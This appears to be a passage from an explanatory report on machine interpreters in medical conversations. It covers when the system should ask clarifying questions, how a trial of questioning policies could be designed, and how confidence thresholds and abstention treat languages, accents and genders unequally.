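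Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025), in *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, show how to collect natural talk. They matched volunteers who had something to discuss, such as a student project, and had them speak different languages through a live translation system for about half an hour. In 14 of these meetings, two annotators marked 222 misunderstandings, some of which they presumably both found. They blamed translation for 36.5 percent and delays or technical faults for 33.8 percent. The remaining 29.7 percent could have happened in any conversation. The speakers showed no sign of noticing 43 percent of the misunderstandings.

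If those proportions are typical, a machine that asks only about its own translation errors could prevent little more than a third of misunderstandings, and its questions might add to the delays. The strongest reason to hope it would help is that some misunderstandings go unnoticed, and people can't repair a problem they don't know about.

After each conversation, researchers would question both people separately. They would ask the mother what she will give her son and when, and compare her answers with the doctor's card. They would ask the doctor what the mother now knows. *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings (2025)* describes a study that combined a comprehension quiz with satisfaction ratings, a short debriefing and the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Both people should fill in the questionnaire,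 since the mother may welcome a question that irritates the doctor.

The trial would have to be much larger than the 2015 trial, which had nine pairs. If 80 percent of pairs reach their goal without questions from the interpreter, researchers would need about 200 conversations per policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 90 percent. Testing four policies would take 800 conversations, or 100 pairs having eight conversations each. The trial would need somewhat more pairs than that because conversations by the same pair tend to have similar outcomes. To draw conclusions about each language separately, researchers would need that many pairs for each language, including at least one language that machines handle badly.

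They should also decide beforehand what each result would mean.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| With selective questions, listeners get more key facts right in both planted and natural talk. | Interrupting is worthwhile if the added time and annoyance are small. |
| Selective questions help only with planted errors. | The questions work, but ordinary talk offers few chances to use them. |
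| Pairs do equally well under every policy. | People repair the errors that matter themselves, so the machine should keep quiet. |
| Random questions help as much as selective ones. | The machine can't tell when to ask. |
| Pairs do best when the machine always asks, and they don't mind. | The machine should simply confirm everything important. |
| Selective questions help at first, but people later say yes to wrong numbers. | The machine asks too often, or asks leading questions. |

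The third result would be the strongest evidence against interrupting, as long as the trial included enough serious errors. If only two doses went wrong in 800 conversations, equal scores would show very little.

### Who gets interrupted

A policy can work well on average and still serve some people badly. If the machine's confidence is too low for a particular language, speakers of that language face needless questions, and if it is too high, they get bad translations with no warning.

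*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the first problem using written requests to a digital assistant in 51 languages. A program acted on a request if a model's confidence about what the user wanted was at least 90 percent, and otherwise sent it to a person. One OpenAI model understood a question about the time in three languages, but its confidence was 98 percent in English, 52 percent in Swahili and 30 percent in Javanese. Overall, 59 percent of English requests met the threshold, as did 36 percent of Swahili requests and 27 percent of Javanese requests. Across three companies' models, the share of requests that met the threshold was 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points higher in English than in other languages, even when the model had understood both versions.

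Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to allow 5 percent errors, but the share of requests that passed was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher for English.

This happens when confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured how often a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. On translated exam questions, seven models averaged 82 percent in English but 60 percent in African languages. To make no more errors than in English, they could answer 7.6 percent of the African-language questions. An interpreter with the same weakness would have to ask about more than nine turns in ten. Correcting the models' overconfidence didn't help, because it didn't change how their answers ranked by confidence.

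The models in Grimbly's study were fairly small, and the questions may have been harder for them in African languages. When Grimbly compared the results in those languages with only the hardest English questions, the gap almost disappeared. The cause makes little difference to a patient, but a developer needs to know whether to improve the translation or the confidence estimates.

Accents can cause the second problem. Peng and colleagues' detector caught 70 percent of the recognition errors in financial calls but only 48 percent in accented English, so more than half of the errors in accented speech passed without a question. Attanasio and colleagues found that White American speakers rated 66 percent of their translations as usable (at least 4 out of 5), compared with 49 percent for Black American speakers and 43 percent for native Hindi speakers. *Connecting the Dots (2026)* reports that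 some recent speech recognizers still have word error rates 10 points higher for minority English accents than for standard ones, and that new versions sometimes widen the gap. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests after every update.

The interpreter's measure of uncertainty can also be biased. According to *FairQE (2026)*, quality estimators tend to score masculine translations higher when the source doesn't indicate gender. An interpreter that relied on such an estimator might interrupt to check *la doctora* more often than *el doctor*.

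Asking more questions won't necessarily help the people who get the worst translations. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let image and text classifiers abstain when they were unsure. Average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often grew. In one test, abstaining half the time raised a classifier's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst-served. In another, the worst-served group's accuracy fell because the classifier was most confident about that group when it was wrong. When Jones and colleagues first trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining helped every group.

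Until translation is equally good in every language, a hospital has to choose whether its machine interpreter should ask the same number of questions in each language or have the same chance of catching an error and the same chance of a false alarm. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies (2026)* explains that a useful system can't do both if error rates differ between groups.

Suppose a machine makes 20 serious errors per 1,000 turns in Spanish and 100 in Burmese, and in both languages it catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of correct turns. Per 1,000 turns, it then interrupts roughly 36 times in Spanish and 98 times in Burmese. If a hospital limited Burmese conversations to 36 interruptions as well, at least 64 of the 100 errors would get through, instead of 20. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a way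 to adjust a classifier to meet set limits on abstention and on differences between groups, but the hospital would still have to choose the limits.

For serious errors, the hospital should accept unequal numbers of questions across languages, because a wrong dose would harm a Burmese-speaking mother more than a short delay. Even then, the machine would miss 20 errors in Burmese and only 4 in Spanish. The hospital should publish the number of needless questions and missed errors for each language, and book a human interpreter for any language in which the machine misses too many errors.
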